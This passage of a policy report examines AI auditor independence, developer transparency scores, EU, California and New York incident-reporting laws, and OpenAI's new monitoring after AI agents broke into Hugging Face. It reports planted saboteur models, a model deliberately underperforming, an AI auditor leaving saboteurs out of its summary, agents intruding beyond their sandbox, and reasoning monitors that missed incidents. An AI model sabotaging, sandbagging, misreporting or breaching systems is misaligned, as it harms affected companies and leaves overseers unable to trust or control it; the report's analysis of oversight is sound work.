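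Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped to design, for a client it could not easily afford to lose. Brundage and colleagues cite Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as a similar warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They want to separate auditing from consulting and bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they examine. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company.

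Even independent financial auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. They promise "reasonable assurance", but the public often takes a clean audit as proof that there is no fraud. The proposal tries to avoid this misunderstanding by listing what each level can't detect, but a customer who sees only "level 2" on a website may never read the list.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

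The cost estimates are very uncertain, but the largest developers could afford even several million dollars a year. A shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle. Many experts own shares in the companies they would have to audit, and strict rules on independence could exclude them. Stein and colleagues studied nine American auditing systems and concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Governments would also struggle to match the industry's salaries.

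Companies have good reason to worry about secrecy and security, because a stolen copy of a model's weights can run without the developer's safeguards. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored computers, as METR's staff did when they visited OpenAI. They could also use secure hardware that lets them test a model without copying it. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

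The amount of access an audit needs depends on the flaw. Anthropic's researcher caught overt saboteurs by reading transcripts, but Taylor and colleagues' auditors exposed a model that was secretly underperforming on purpose only after they could train the models. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI-written summaries for sensitive material. This is risky if auditors have no other evidence, since Anthropic's AI auditor left two of three saboteurs out of its overall report.

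The hardest objection to answer is that audits can become box-ticking. Fixed standards soon become outdated, and companies learn to meet them without becoming safer, but vague standards let companies look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals and letting the methods change. The oversight body would check audits by asking other auditors to repeat them. It could also test auditors on models with planted flaws. If it kept changing the flaws, auditors could not pass merely by completing the paperwork.

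### What developers publish

Most outsiders have to rely on what developers choose to publish. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models and practices. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models after release.

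The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so IBM's score doesn't show that its models are safer than xAI's. A developer can earn a point for describing a safeguard that works badly.

Some developers also publish the evidence behind a conclusion. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a separate review by METR. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits at level 1. The report's evidence included Anthropic's own audits of its models before release. Three months later,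 Treutlein and colleagues tested that auditing method on planted saboteurs, so readers could judge how much weight to give it.

Such openness is unusual. According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards often give few details about outside tests and sometimes don't name the testers. Most testers get only the access an ordinary customer has, and their testing time can be cut from weeks to days.

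### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring some disclosure. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains how to comply. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

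| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Risk assessments | Developers give regulators a safety report on each model | Large developers publish summaries when they release a model | Large developers publish their safety plans |
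| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The reporting deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so they would not have exposed the Claude break-ins that Anthropic overlooked for months. A company that searches its records carefully will have more incidents to report than one that doesn't, so regulators could mistake the careful company for the more dangerous one.

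The definitions of reportable incidents also leave gaps. In California, most categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has led to harm. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but it might still count under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, but not an escape from the sandbox, so lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applies. California also keeps incident reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries, so customers would not learn from them which developer had a problem.

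### Models that never go on sale

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out a possible gap in the EU's rules. The duty to report serious incidents applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the internal research model that did most of the damage. If this reading is right, a developer would not have to tell the EU about a serious incident involving its most capable model if that model was unreleased.

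One reply is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part in the attack, although in much smaller numbers. Another is that the AI Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses only if they don't affect people's rights, and a break-in at another company might. But a preamble has less legal force than the law's main text, which exempts research and testing before a model's release. Regulators or courts will have to settle the question.

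On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both companies had disclosed their agents' break-ins. The Commission can demand documents, so it could ask who at OpenAI knew about the early warnings, a subject that METR's agreement with the company excluded.

California's law deals more directly with models used inside the company. It requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, though the state still has to rely on the company's account.

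American states are also seeking records. According to The Next Web, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders could use these transcripts to check a company's account, but the transcripts can contain stolen passwords and working attacks. If companies removed the dangerous material before publishing, a regulator or auditor would need to see the full version to confirm that they had removed nothing else.

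### OpenAI's test of its new monitoring

Since the attack, OpenAI has expanded its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

A test on a known past case makes a monitor look better than it is, because its developers know what the attack looked like and can adjust the monitor until it catches that attack. Catching one attack also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise in ordinary runs, or whether it would recognise a different kind of attack. Anthropic's new monitors of models' reasoning, for example, missed the Mythos 5 incident.

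An earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the run continue after the alert of June 27. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds. These changes could matter more than the extra day of warning.

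OpenAI is also adding automatic tests of whether its security controls work. If the tests include attacks that the monitor's developers haven't seen, they could reveal how often the monitor misses such attacks.
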